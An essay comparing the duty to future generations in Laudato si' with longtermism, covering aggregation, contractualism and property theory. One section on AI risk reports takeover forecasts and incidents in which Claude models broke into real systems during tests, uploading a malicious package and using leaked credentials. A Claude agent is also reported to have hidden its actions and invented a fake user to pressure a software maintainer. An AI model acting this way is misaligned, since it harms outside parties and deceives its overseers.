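# Intergenerational solidarity in Laudato si' and duties to future generations: how it differs from longtermism and whether it applies to advanced AI

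## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

Pope Francis's *Laudato si'* (2015) is a letter on the environment. Francis, who led the Catholic Church from 2013 until his death in 2025, took the title ("Praise be to you") from a song of Saint Francis of Assisi. Most of the letter concerns climate, water, waste and poverty, but in one short passage he makes the more general claim that people alive now owe something to people who will live later. He says this is a matter of justice, because the world that people now have received also belongs to those who will live later. He calls this bond intergenerational solidarity.

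Some contemporary philosophers have reached a similar-sounding conclusion for different reasons. Longtermism is the view that making the distant future go better should be one of the main moral aims of people alive today. The best-known argument for it rests on how many people could live in that future.

Laudato si' and longtermism both treat future generations as a serious moral concern, and much of their practical advice overlaps. They differ over whether we owe something to people not yet born because their welfare adds up to a large total or because of our relationship to them, as holders of something that is also theirs. A duty based on a total grows with the number of people counted and can in principle outweigh every other duty. A duty based on a relationship does not grow in this way, but its defenders have to explain how anyone can have a relationship with people who do not exist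 yet, and who may never exist if we choose badly. Advanced artificial intelligence poses difficulties for both accounts, since some researchers think that decisions about it in the next few years could determine whether there are later generations at all and who governs them.

### What an encyclical is, and whom it binds

*Laudato si'* is an encyclical, a formal teaching letter from a pope. Popes write encyclicals primarily to bishops, but also to Catholics generally and to all people, according to Catholic World Report's *EWTN News explains* (2026). The letters belong to the "ordinary magisterium", the pope's everyday teaching authority, rather than to the rare solemn definitions that Catholics hold to be infallible. An encyclical is therefore not infallible as a whole, but Catholics still owe it "religious submission of the intellect and will", a formula that the California Catholic Conference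 repeats. In 1950, Pius XII rejected the idea that Catholics may withhold assent from an encyclical merely because the pope is not using his supreme power in it, in a passage that Omnes quotes in *Pope's teachings*.

Catholics do not owe every social teaching the same degree of assent, however. According to the standard handbook, the Pontifical Council for Justice and Peace's *Compendium of the Social Doctrine of the Church* (2004), the weight of a teaching depends on its nature, on how far it is independent of changing circumstances, and on how often the Church invokes it. *Laudato si'* states a principle when it says that justice binds us to later generations. Its claim that trading in carbon credits may feed speculation without cutting emissions is a judgement about a policy instrument, which a Catholic economist has far more room to dispute. Francis himself acknowledges that on many concrete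 questions the Church has no reason to offer a definitive opinion. A contributor to First Things makes the same distinction in *Re: Are Social Encyclicals Binding on Catholics?*, treating solidarity and the limits of private property as authoritative and particulars as closer to pastoral guidance. Any conclusion that a Catholic draws from the encyclical about how to license or pause an AI model would be much closer to the remark on carbon credits than to the principle.

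Francis also wrote for readers outside the Church, addressing "every person living on this planet". His precedent was *Pacem in Terris* (1963), which John XXIII wrote under the threat of nuclear war. The Pontifical Council identifies it as the first Church document addressed also to "all men of good will". Francis saw environmental decline as a danger of comparable reach, and he wanted everyone included in the discussion because it affects everyone.

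There is also a doctrinal reason. Catholic social teaching is the body of papal and conciliar teaching on society, economy and politics that Leo XIII began in 1891 with *Rerum Novarum*, an encyclical on the condition of industrial workers. The Pontifical Council grounds this teaching in reason and human nature as well as in revelation, and concludes that anyone can accept it. Francis still gives a chapter to the Bible, and he asks why a document for all people of good will should contain one. He answers that faith gives believers further motives to care for nature and for the vulnerable, though others may find motive enough in being human, and that a problem this complicated requires every form of wisdom.

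A reader who is not Catholic has to judge the argument on its merits, because the pope's office gives them no further reason to accept it. The argument relies on the idea that the world is a gift, which is easier to accept if one believes in a giver.

### Three principles from Catholic social teaching

Francis bases his claim about future people on older ideas. One is the *common good*, the set of social conditions that let persons and groups reach their fulfilment. The words "sum total" in the official definition refer to these conditions, such as a sound legal system or a protected environment. The Pontifical Council explicitly denies that the common good is the simple sum of each person's private goods. People can attain and keep the common good only together.

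*Solidarity* means both the fact that people depend on one another and the firm determination to act for the good of all and of each person. The Council distinguishes it from a vague feeling of compassion. The *universal destination of goods* is the principle that God meant the earth and its goods for everyone's use. Private property is legitimate under this principle, but always subordinate to that purpose. Francis extends all three ideas across time, so that "everyone" includes future generations.

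### Adding up claims

*Aggregation* means adding gains and losses across different people and judging an outcome by the total. Readers need this idea to understand what it means for a duty not to rest on a total. The philosopher Patrick Tomlin opens *On Limited Aggregation* with two choices. In the first, you can save one person from death or some larger number from a mild headache. In the second, you can save one person from death or some larger number from paralysis.

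On *full aggregation* (Tomlin's term is Pure Aggregation) the two choices have the same structure, and in each the answer depends on the number. Let a death be as bad as D and a headache as bad as h. Then N headaches outweigh the death as soon as

N × h > D, that is, as soon as N > D/h.

Under full aggregation, if a death is ten million times as bad as a headache, then ten million and one headaches are worse than the death, and you should let the person die to prevent them. A larger ratio only raises the number of headaches needed. To avoid this result altogether, you must give the headache no weight or the death infinite weight, and both are hard to believe. A headache harms the person who has it, and people don't treat death as infinitely bad, since they accept a tiny risk of a fatal crash when they drive to a pharmacy for painkillers. The best thing to be said for full aggregation is that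 every person's pain counts equally, no matter how many others are suffering.

Most people still find it hard to accept that preventing enough headaches could matter more than saving a life, yet few want to ignore the number of people affected. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, describes two judgements that many people hold together. We ought to save a large number of people from being permanently bedridden rather than save one from death, but we ought to save one from death rather than save any number of people from a very minor harm.

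*Limited aggregation* is the attempt to make those judgements fit together, usually by counting only relevant claims. Hart explains that a claim is relevant if it is sufficiently close in size to the claim it competes with. One compares each claim with the most serious claim on the other side, discards those that are too slight, and adds up the rest. When the competing claim is a death, cases of paralysis count because paralysis is close enough in severity, but headaches do not count even if there are ten million of them. Voorhoeve calls his version "Aggregate Relevant Claims".

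This device can produce circular verdicts. Enough cases of paralysis can outweigh one death, and enough lost hands can presumably outweigh a case of paralysis. The sequence can continue through broken fingers and sprains down to headaches, with each harm close enough to the one above it to count. Each step favours the larger group with the slightly smaller harm, but the single death outweighs any number of headaches. Someone who wants to rank outcomes from best to worst will consider this a decisive objection. A defender can reply that limited aggregation concerns what we ought to do given the options in front of us, and need not rank outcomes at all. Philosophers still dispute whether that reply is good enough.

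In the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version of *contractualism*, an act is wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. To choose between principles, contractualists ask what complaint each person would have against each principle on their own behalf, and compare these complaints one pair at a time. They adopt the principle whose strongest complaint is weaker than the strongest complaint against any alternative. Groups have no complaints of their own. In the headache case, each of the ten million people opposing the dying person can complain of only one headache, so the dying person has the stronger complaint in every comparison.

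Followed strictly, the same procedure requires us to save one person from death even if any number of others become paralysed, which many people find too severe. Scanlon's own book on the theory left some room for counting harms that are nearly as serious, and some versions of contractualism do not use pairwise comparison at all. Scanlon now has more basic doubts. In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon (2025) still finds it appealing to think that morality is centrally about whether we can justify our actions to others, but suspects that building a specific moral theory on this idea may well have been a mistake.

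Risk also makes it harder to compare people's complaints in pairs. Suppose that a policy will kill one person out of forty million, nobody knows which, and that under the only alternative one known man will certainly lose his leg. Before anyone knows who will die, each of the forty million faces a chance of death no greater than the one people accept when they cross a road. None of them has much of a complaint, so the man keeps his leg. But if we judge the policy after the death, the person who died has a plainly greater complaint than the man. Contractualists disagree about which viewpoint is right. Their disagreement matters for future generations because most harms to the distant future are also small chances spread over people nobody can name. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on contractualism has one section on whether the theory can avoid aggregation and another on whether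 it can protect future people.

Neither Catholic teaching nor contractualism derives duties from a total, but they have different starting points. Contractualism begins with individuals and their separate complaints, whereas Catholic teaching begins with a common good that people hold jointly. The Pontifical Council dismisses a "contractualistic" vision of justice as reductive, though its target seems to be the idea that justice is merely a human convention, which is not Scanlon's view.

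### What "advanced AI risk" means

The phrase covers three outcomes that people tend to conflate when they talk about the dangers of AI. The first is loss of human control, in which AI systems pursue their own goals and people can no longer stop or correct them. The second is human extinction, which could result from a loss of control or from human misuse of AI. The third is permanent domination by a few, in which AI systems obey a small group that nobody else can ever remove. Biased hiring software and lost jobs are serious, but the phrase doesn't cover them because later generations could still put them right.

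Paul Christiano pioneered the training of AI models on human ratings of their answers and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In Toronto in November 2026, he described an AI takeover as a situation in which AI systems "call the shots" (transcribed in *Driverless*, Wells 2026). He said that you, he or Donald Trump could no more stop them than you or Christiano could stop the US military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die in a takeover. Even if nobody did, he would consider it terrible because it would end human sovereignty and self-determination.

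Christiano told the same audience that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Field (2026) reports this warning in *'Sock puppets'*, along with an admission by Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern neural networks, that nobody knows how to keep a superintelligent system under control. If development continues as fast as possible, Christiano puts the three-year risk at "something like a coin flip". Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano, speaking as a private citizen on a podcast a week later, said the risk over the next year looks more like 10% than 1%. Christiano knows the technology from the inside, but his estimates are one expert's judgements rather than measurements, and they depend heavily on how fast the companies develop AI.

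The evidence about present systems is more mundane and in some ways more useful. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. It kept asserting that its surroundings were simulated. When Anthropic's researchers re-ran the episode with stronger hints that the target was real, the model mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

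Anthropic blamed biased reasoning and recklessness in pursuit of an assigned task. It found no goals beyond the task, no coordination between models and no attempt at concealment, and a search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as bad. In a simulated replay, two newer models took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, against about 80% for Mythos 5. None of this is a takeover or close to one, but Anthropic's checks before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. Its assessment also leaves out a separate, more troubling incident from tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. By Christiano's account, which Field reports, a Claude agent hid what it had done and invented a fake user to pressure the human maintainer of a piece of software.

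If Christiano's estimates are even roughly right, a person alive today has a weighty complaint on her own behalf, because she faces a 10% chance of takeover within a year, with many deaths reasonably likely. Contractualists and others can therefore object to running that risk without appealing to billions of future lives. Later generations also matter to the argument because all three outcomes are permanent, and the people who would live under them, or never live at all, have no part in the decision.

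## What Laudato si' says about future generations, and the teaching behind it

Francis sets out what people owe to later generations in four of the 246 paragraphs of *Laudato si'*, numbers 159 to 162. They close the chapter on integral ecology, his term for treating environmental, economic and social problems as connected. Just before them, Francis argues that in a world with so much injustice, commitment to the common good requires siding first with the poorest. Agius (2021), in *Our Common Home belongs to all Generations*, treats the move from the poor to future generations as a natural step, because unborn people, like the poor, suffer the consequences of decisions in which they have no voice.

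### The four paragraphs

Francis begins paragraph 159 by extending the common good to future generations. He thinks the global economic crises have shown how much damage people do when they forget their common destiny, which "cannot exclude those who come after us". He concludes that nobody can now speak of sustainable development without intergenerational solidarity. So far, his argument is that future people belong to the community whose good is at issue.

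He then gives a different reason. When we ask what kind of world we are leaving behind, he says, we realise that our own world came to us as a gift that we must share. He calls solidarity with later generations "a basic question of justice" and says it is not optional, because the world belongs to them too. On this view, our duty to them is more like returning a lost wallet to its owner than giving money to a stranger. Francis ends by citing the Portuguese bishops, who describe the environment as on loan to each generation, which must then hand it on.

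In the middle of this paragraph, Francis writes that because the world is a gift, we can no longer view reality "in a purely utilitarian way". He explains in the same sentence that he means an outlook in which efficiency and productivity serve only our individual benefit. The phrase is easy to misread because in philosophy, utilitarianism is the theory that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total well-being, with everyone's well-being counting equally. A philosophical utilitarian would condemn the outlook Francis describes as firmly as he does, because it ignores everybody else's well-being. A longtermist could also accept his sentence without giving up any part of longtermism.

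Francis accepts weighing consequences. In paragraph 184, which Agius quotes, he wants decisions about environmental risks to be based on a comparison of the risks and benefits of the alternatives. Agius still maintains that the "greater good" in Francis's thought is not utilitarian, because it has a place for everyone, including future generations. That reason is inadequate, since utilitarians also count everyone when they add up welfare. If Catholic teaching has a good reason to reject adding up welfare, it has to come from the idea of the common good itself, and paragraph 159 does not provide it.

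Paragraph 160 opens with the question of what kind of world we want to leave to children who are now growing up. Miller (2016), in *Deep Responsibility for the Deep Future*, points out that the Vatican's guide places this question at the heart of the encyclical. Francis thinks people who ask it are asking about the world's direction, meaning and values. In his view, concern for ecology will achieve little unless they also ask why they are here and what their work is for. He says it is no longer enough to state that we should be concerned for future generations; we must also see that "what is at stake is our own dignity".

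In paragraph 160, Francis says that concern for our descendants is insufficient and that our own dignity is at stake in the planet we leave them. He does not reject that concern. If we ruin the planet, we disgrace ourselves because we wrong them, just as a guardian who spends a child's inheritance disgraces himself by wronging the child. The appeal to dignity gives living people a further reason to act, and they can feel its force without knowing who later people will be or how many there will be. Agius argues that later people have a dignity of their own as members of the human species, and that although we do not know their wishes, we can safely assume they will want their freedom and a healthy environment. That is plausible, but it goes beyond paragraph 160, where Francis speaks only of our own dignity.

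In paragraph 161 Francis writes that people can no longer meet "doomsday predictions" with irony or disdain. He warns that we may leave coming generations "debris, desolation and filth", and that our way of life can only bring on catastrophes of the kind that already strike some regions from time to time. He calls for decisive action now, and asks his readers to reflect on their accountability to those who will have to endure the consequences. Accountability normally requires somebody who can demand an account, which unborn people cannot do. Francis deals with this by imagining them at a later date. In paragraph 169, on failed climate negotiations, he predicts that those who suffer the results will not forget this failure of conscience. He assumes throughout that there will be people living badly in a damaged world, and does not discuss human extinction.

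In paragraph 162 Francis blames individualism and a "culture of instant gratification" for our failure to take future generations seriously. He adds that today's poor, whose lives are short, cannot keep waiting, and he quotes Benedict XVI on the need for solidarity within generations as well as between them.

### The argument in steps

Francis writes as a pastor and does not number his premises. If one puts his claims in order and writes out what he leaves unstated, the argument looks roughly like this:

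1. The people now alive did not make the natural world. They received it. (A secular reader can accept this.)
2. God gave the world, and gave it for the use of all human beings. (This needs belief in God.)
3. "All human beings" includes those who will live later. (A believer can infer this from God's purpose in giving. A secular reader needs some other reason to count later people among the owners.)
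4. So the world belongs to later people as well as to us. (This follows from 1, 2 and 3.)
5. It is unjust to ruin or use up what also belongs to others. (A secular reader can accept this.)
6. People now alive can ruin the world for those who come later, and are on course to do so. (This is a claim about the facts, which anyone can check.)

Conclusion: justice requires the people now alive to hand on a habitable world.

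Northcott (2016), in *Planetary Moral Economy and Creaturely Redemption in Laudato Si’*, similarly reads the encyclical as teaching that ecological destruction is morally wrong partly because it denies the fruits of the earth to the poor and to future generations. If that is right, the destruction wrongs people by depriving them of something they have a claim to, and a larger gain for someone else would not automatically cancel that wrong.

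The argument depends mostly on the second premise, the universal destination of goods, which adds that the gift of the world was meant for others too. Without that premise, calling the world a gift creates no duty to share it. If your aunt gives you a watch, you may keep it or sell it, and you have to share it only if she meant it for others as well. In paragraph 93, which Agius discusses at length, Francis says that people of every belief agree that the earth is a "shared inheritance", and that for believers this becomes a question of fidelity to the Creator. But he asserts this agreement without arguing for it, and many people think that land and minerals belong to whoever holds the title.

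The most obvious secular replacement for the second premise is that nobody made the world or earned an early place in history, so no generation has a better claim to the world than any other. This doesn't establish shared ownership, because if nobody has a special claim, the world might belong to everyone or to no one. A secular reader could also leave ownership aside and rely on Francis's statement at the start of paragraph 159 that later people belong to the same human community as we do. She would then have to explain what makes people who will never meet into one community.

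In paragraph 38 of *Sollicitudo Rei Socialis*, an encyclical on development, Pope John Paul II (1987) calls God's will the only true foundation of an absolutely binding ethic. He still hopes that people without an explicit faith will recognise how urgently attitudes to other people and to nature need to change. On his view, an unbeliever can reach the right conclusion but cannot fully explain why it binds her whatever she has to give up.

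### From Paul VI to Benedict XVI

Nearly all of this teaching predates Francis. In *Populorum Progressio*, an encyclical about poor countries, Paul VI (1967) wrote that we are the heirs of earlier generations and benefit from the efforts of our contemporaries, so we have obligations to everyone and cannot disregard the welfare of those who will come after us. This argument is closer to reciprocity than to the idea of a gift from God. We cannot return anything to the dead, so we give what we owe them to the people who come next. This reasoning does not require belief in God, and families often use it when they talk about a farm or a business.

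Paul VI's reasoning has a weakness that Francis's does not. If we owe something to our successors because our predecessors were good to us, a generation that inherited mostly debts and ruins would seem to owe very little. On Francis's argument, that generation would still have a duty to hand on what was left, because the world belongs to later people however badly earlier generations behaved. Paul VI also seems to mean a different inheritance, the product of civilisations and human effort, whereas Francis is talking about a natural world that no generation produced.

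Five paragraphs later, Paul VI teaches that God intended the earth for the use of all. He quotes Ambrose, a fourth-century bishop of Milan, who told the rich that when they give to a poor man, they are returning what belongs to him. This teaching concerns rich and poor people who are alive at the same time. These passages contain both ideas that Francis later used, a duty to successors and an earth meant for everyone, but Paul VI does not connect them there.

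The environment entered papal teaching rather suddenly. Piccioni (2022) describes the Catholic Church of 1968 to 1970 as culturally and politically backward on the subject, and traces the change to a circular letter sent in December 1970 by Maurice Strong, the organiser of the United Nations environment conference in Stockholm. When the conference opened in June 1972, Paul VI (1972), in *Message of His Holiness Paul VI to Mr. Maurice F. Strong*, urged his generation to look beyond immediate goals and "prepare a hospitable earth for future generations". He warned that technical measures would fail without a radical change in mentality, and Francis makes a very similar point in paragraph 160 of *Laudato si'*.

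Paul VI also used two terms from Roman law, calling the environment a *res omnium*, a thing that belongs to everyone, and not a *res nullius*, a thing that belongs to nobody. The secular reader of paragraph 159 faces the same choice. If the world belongs to nobody, the first people to arrive may take what they like. Paul VI states that it belongs to everyone and infers that no one may possess it absolutely, but he offers the secular reader no proof. On World Environment Day five years later, Paul VI (1977) repeated the appeal and described people as custodians who hand over a healthy environment to future generations.

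Agius dates the Church's intergenerational outlook to the early 1980s, although his list of papal statements begins with the Stockholm message. In the 1980s, John Paul II joined the two ideas that Paul VI had kept apart. In a 1985 address in Nairobi, which Agius quotes, the pope said that people must use nature by criteria that take account of the needs of future generations. He connected this with the fact that created goods are "directed to the good of all humanity", which now included people who did not yet exist.

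In paragraph 34 of *Sollicitudo Rei Socialis*, John Paul II argued that some natural resources are not renewable, and that people who use them as though they had absolute dominion endanger the supply for the present generation and, above all, for later ones. *The Ecological Crisis*, his message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 1990, warned against interfering in one part of an ecosystem without attending to the effects elsewhere and to the well-being of future generations. The Los Angeles Times article *Pope Pleads for Right to a Safe Environment* described the message as the first papal document devoted exclusively to ecology. It also reported that he wanted a new charter of human rights to include a safe environment, and that he blamed a lifestyle of "instant gratification", a phrase Francis uses in paragraph 162 of *Laudato si'*. John Paul II referred again to duties towards future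 generations in paragraph 37 of *Centesimus annus* (1991).

The term "intergenerational solidarity" was in use in Rome by 2004, when the Pontifical Academy of Social Sciences, a body of scholars that advises the Vatican, published the proceedings of its tenth plenary session as *Intergenerational Solidarity, Welfare and Human Ecology*. That year the Pontifical Council for Justice and Peace quoted Paul VI's sentence about heirs in its *Compendium* and applied it to the environment.

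Benedict XVI, Francis's predecessor, came closest to the wording of paragraph 159. In his encyclical *Caritas in Veritate* (2009), as Agius records, he called the environment God's gift to everyone and asked for development projects marked by "solidarity and intergenerational justice" (paragraph 48). In paragraph 50 he wrote that we have a grave duty to hand on the earth in such a condition that future generations "can worthily inhabit it and continue to cultivate it". In his peace message for 2010 he said that intergenerational solidarity was urgently needed, and that we may not pass the cost of our use of common resources on to future generations.

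By 2010, Church teaching already included the ideas of gift, solidarity, justice and handing on. Agius acknowledges that the subject was not new, but credits *Laudato si'* with a "paradigm shift" in how the Church understands the present crisis. The encyclical changed the duty itself less. Earlier popes had mostly described how the living should behave, as farsighted stewards of something God entrusted to them. Francis says explicitly that the world also belongs to later generations. This makes some practical difference, because later generations, as co-owners, have their own complaint against bad stewards, who would otherwise answer to God. Even this idea has a precedent in Paul VI's *res omnium*.

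By the time of Laudato si', popes had been repeating the duty to future generations for almost fifty years. Repetition adds to a teaching's weight, so the duty has more authority for Catholics than it would if it appeared only in that letter's four paragraphs.

### How far ahead Francis looks

No pope says in these passages how many generations he has in mind. Miller, a theologian at Creighton University, finds the word "future" 29 times in *Laudato si'* and thinks Francis wavers between being specific and being vague. When Francis is specific, he speaks of extraordinary climate change within this century (paragraph 24) or of children now growing up (paragraph 160). When he looks further ahead he becomes vague, as when he writes that people will feel the effects of climate change "for a long time to come" (paragraph 170). Miller considers this vagueness understandable but inadequate, because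 people do not feel responsible for a future they cannot picture.

To help them picture it, Miller turns to climate science. About a quarter of the carbon dioxide that people release will still affect the climate after a thousand years, 12% after ten thousand years, and perhaps 7% after several hundred thousand. On the course the world was following in 2016, Miller expected the concentration in the air to reach 560 parts per million by 2050. From that level, the atmosphere and the chemistry of the oceans could take up to 400,000 years to return to their present state. If a generation lasts 25 years, this comes to

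400,000 / 25 = 16,000 generations.

Miller doubts that readers of *Laudato si'* have anything like this in mind when they read "future generations". The number is even larger for coral reefs. Each of the five great mass extinctions left the Earth without living reefs for at least four million years, or 160,000 generations, and Miller fears that rising emissions could commit the world to a sixth extinction. These figures are outer limits rather than forecasts, but they show that some effects of what people do now could outlast any civilisation.

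Miller also criticises the image of the loan because it suggests a resource, such as a forest or a stock of fish, that one generation passes to the next. With climate change, people are destabilising a system rather than using up a resource, and that system may react violently for tens of thousands of years. If a borrower returns a field with fewer trees, the damage is limited and the next holder can plant more. The image has no obvious equivalent for damage that keeps growing after the borrower has gone.

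Agius adopts Miller's term "deep future" but disagrees with him about what the text says. Agius writes that Francis means the far-distant future by "the future", and that the remark about effects lasting a long time is "unequivocal" evidence of this. In the next paragraph, however, Agius calls the encyclical's language about the future "sometimes equivocal" and lists most of the passages Miller listed. Paragraph 36, which he also cites, is stronger evidence. There Francis condemns making "the rest of humanity, present and future" bear the effects of environmental damage, though that phrase doesn't contain a date either. Miller's reading of what Francis had in mind is more convincing.

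Christians may have a further reason to hesitate over such long periods. They pray for the coming of God's kingdom, and some expect it soon, which would give them little reason to worry about the 16,000th generation. Miller cites a 2014 American survey in which 49% of respondents connected the severity of recent natural disasters with the end times described in the Bible. In the same survey, 39% of respondents believed that God would step in to prevent humans from destroying the Earth, as did 61% of Hispanic Catholics.

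Miller replies that nobody knows when history will end, and that life on Earth has so far recovered from every mass extinction. He concludes that Christians should be open to the possibility that God intends a very long history. He also notes that in the Gospels the risen Jesus still carries the wounds of his crucifixion, and infers that what people do in history keeps its significance even after God has brought history to its fulfilment. In a later paper, *The Christian Imagination and the Anthropocene*, Miller extends our responsibility to effects lasting thousands to millions of years.

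Whichever generations Francis had in mind, his main premise has no time limit. If the world belongs to those who will follow us, it belongs to someone born in ten thousand years as much as to a child born next year. The image of the world as a loan is different, because it connects each generation only with the next. This usually makes no practical difference, since if every generation passes the world on in good order, the thousandth will receive it that way too.

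It makes a difference if the damage is delayed. Suppose one generation buries poisonous waste in containers that will last five hundred years. It leaves a clean planet to its children, who leave a clean planet to theirs, and the poison reaches people some twenty generations later, although nobody has cheated their immediate successors. Carbon dioxide behaves a little like this, because the oceans take a long time to warm and then keep temperatures high for about a thousand years. One can explain why burying the waste is wrong by appealing directly to the later people's share in the world, or by reading the terms of the loan more strictly, so that each generation has to leave the world in a state that its successors can pass on in turn. Benedict's phrase about people who can "continue to cultivate" the earth fits the stricter reading better.

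## The world as a shared inheritance

Anyone who objects to the buried waste on behalf of people born five hundred years later has to explain what claim those people have on the planet. The Catholic explanation is the universal destination of goods. Francis sets out this principle in paragraphs 67 and 93 to 95 of *Laudato si'*, well before he turns to future generations, and most of what he says there is about property.

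### Owners as administrators

In paragraph 67, Francis answers critics who blame the Bible for the exploitation of nature on the grounds that God gives human beings "dominion" over the earth in Genesis. He replies that Genesis also tells people to "till and keep" the garden of the world, and that keeping means protecting. He concludes that each community may take what it needs for subsistence, but must also protect the earth and keep it fruitful for coming generations. He also cites a law in Leviticus that forbids the Israelites to sell land permanently, because the land is God's and they are only staying on it.

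Francis writes in paragraph 75 that God alone owns the earth. All people have a right to use it. Individuals may also hold a particular field or house as their own, but according to paragraph 95 they do so "only to administer it for the good of all". When Francis later says that the world belongs to those who will follow us, he presumably means that they share this right of use.

Francis explains how this right limits private ownership by borrowing John Paul II's image of a "social mortgage" on all private property. A homeowner with a mortgage holds the title to the house, but the bank has a prior claim on its value. People with nothing to farm gain little from a right to use the earth. Francis also quotes the bishops of Paraguay, who want every peasant farmer to have a reasonable plot of land, credit, insurance and access to markets.

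Francis finds the same idea in the laws of ancient Israel. A farmer could own a field, but he could not reap it to the edge, because the edges were for the poor and foreigners. Every seventh year he had to let the land rest. The first law helped people alive at the time, while the second would also have helped whoever farmed the soil afterwards.

Agius traces the principle to the theologians of the early Church. Clement of Alexandria, who died in about 216, taught that people should own things to be self-sufficient and to live in fellowship with others, so there is no point in holding more than they need. Ambrose wrote that nature produced a common right for all and that greed turned it into a right for a few. John Chrysostom, a bishop of Constantinople who died in 407, observed that people live peacefully with the things God left in common, such as the sun, the air and the sea, and begin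 to quarrel when somebody tries to claim one of them.

Thomas Aquinas gave the teaching its classic form in the thirteenth century, in his discussion of theft in the *Summa Theologiae* (II-II, q. 66). He separates the power to acquire and distribute goods from their use. Individuals may hold that power privately, because people take better care of what they own, keep their affairs in better order and quarrel less. (On the last point he nearly contradicts Chrysostom.) But they should treat the use of their goods as common and share readily with people in need. He also concludes that someone in urgent and obvious need who takes another person's goods is not, properly speaking, a thief.

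The passages that Agius quotes from the early theologians are about rich and poor neighbours, and none mentions people who are not yet born. Agius therefore overstates the case when he writes that these theologians had already developed today's sense of solidarity between generations "extensively". His argument for extending the principle is better than his historical claim. He argues that God gave the fruits of the earth to sustain the whole human family, excluding nobody, and that people who will live later belong to that family and so have the same right not to be excluded. Ambrose's rich man could not defeat a poor man's claim by pointing out that he had reached the land first, and it is hard to see why a whole generation could defeat later people's claims that way.

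Agius also cites God's promise of Canaan to Abraham and his descendants. The promise shows that the biblical writers thought a gift could be made to people who did not yet exist. But it concerns one people and one country, so it cannot prove that the earth is for everyone.

### Why the duty does not depend on a total

Suppose a woman leaves £100,000 with a trustee, who must pass it on to her grandchildren when they grow up. He spends it on a year of travel, which he enjoys far more than the grandchildren, who are comfortably off, would ever have enjoyed the money. Hardly anyone would accept that as a defence, because the money was for the grandchildren. But if only the total of enjoyment mattered, he would have done the right thing.

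He may not spend the money whether she had one grandchild or twelve. If there are twelve, he wrongs more people, and perhaps that makes his conduct worse, but wronging one is enough to make it wrong, and he can know this without counting them. In the same way, a generation that ruins the earth wrongs its successors, however many there are and however well it lived in the meantime.

A utilitarian can condemn the trustee too, since people would stop setting up trusts if trustees could break them whenever they had a better use for the money. That reason is sound, but it concerns the effects on everybody else. On the Catholic view, the grandchildren would have a complaint even if nobody found out about the breach.

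A trust also limits how much the trustee has to give up. Gosseries (2008), in *Theories of intergenerational justice*, uses a bag of seeds to show that a duty to maximise a total has no such limit. People can eat the seeds or sow them, and sown seeds multiply. If the aim is the largest possible welfare over all time, the first generations must consume less so that later ones can have more. And since no generation knows that it is the last, each would have to go on saving, and nobody would ever enjoy the harvest. Utilitarians can soften this result, because extra goods do less for richer descendants who already have plenty, which reduces the gain from saving for them. The trustee doesn't face this problem, because he has to hand on the estate but isn't expected to make it as large as possible.

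The comparison is inexact because an ordinary trustee may not live off the estate, whereas each generation is one of the heirs and may use the earth for itself. A closer comparison is usufruct, the legal right to use someone else's property and take its fruits without damaging it. A person with the usufruct of an orchard may eat the apples but may not sell the trees for timber. Gosseries collects several legal images of this kind, including Thomas Jefferson's 1789 statement that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living", which fits paragraph 67 of *Laudato si'* very well.

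The image of a loan fits less well if the lenders are our children, because a lender normally has the thing before the borrower does. Agius quotes the popular saying that we borrow the earth from our children, and concludes that our forefathers did not give it to us. The Portuguese bishops whom Francis cites avoid this difficulty because they say only that the environment is on loan to each generation, so a believer can take God to be the lender.

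### Dividing a fixed stock

An orchard bears fruit every year, but a copper mine does not. Suppose that the earth contains one million tonnes of some metal, that people can use each tonne only once, and that all generations have an equal claim to it. If S is the stock and n is the number of generations, each generation may take

S / n.

With ten generations, each gets 100,000 tonnes; with a thousand, each gets 1,000 tonnes; and with 16,000, the number that Miller's climate figures implied, each gets 62.5 tonnes. As n grows without limit, the share shrinks towards zero. Nobody knows n, so a generation that wanted to be certain of not taking too much would have to leave all the metal in the ground, and so would every other generation. The metal would then benefit nobody, although Francis says that the fruits of the earth are "meant to benefit everyone".

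Letting each generation take 1% of whatever is left doesn't help much. Some metal would always remain, but the first generation would get 10,000 tonnes, the hundredth about 3,700, and the thousandth less than half a tonne.

"Hand it on" therefore cannot mean equal shares of everything. The early theologians did not face this problem, because one person's use of Chrysostom's sun and air leaves just as much for the next, and Ambrose was thinking of land that a limited number of neighbours could divide. Handing on the earth could mean at least three other things.

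The simplest rule is to keep renewable stocks intact. If a forest of 10,000 trees grows by 2% a year, people can cut 200 trees every year forever. A duty that doesn't depend on a total needs a rule like this, which works for any number of generations. The rule also works for fish, soil and fresh water, and one could extend it to a stable climate. It gives no guidance about the metal, except perhaps to leave it alone.

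Another possibility is to replace what we use. Gosseries imagines each generation passing on a basket of capital, broadly defined to include technology, institutions and culture as well as nature. On this approach, people may burn oil if they leave behind something that serves their successors equally well, such as power stations that don't need oil. The Supreme Court of India took a similar approach in 2014, when it allowed iron mining in Goa only if there was a trust fund for future generations. It also appointed experts to determine a limit on how much ore companies could dig up each year. Edith Brown Weiss, an American international lawyer, describes the case in *Marshalling the Planetary Trust* (2024).

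It is hard to know which goods can replace which. A fund can make up for lost iron, but it is much less clear that motorways can make up for lost species, and Gosseries leaves that question open. We also have to decide how large the basket must be. Suppose our grandparents' emissions alone will make the climate worse for our grandchildren. Gosseries derives from John Locke's theory of property a rule that we must leave our successors only what they would have had without us, which would let us pass on that damage without repairing it. If we must instead leave them as much as we received, we have to make up for the damage. The idea of a trust seems to favour this stricter rule, since a trustee who takes over a neglected estate cannot simply let it decay further, but Francis does not discuss the case.

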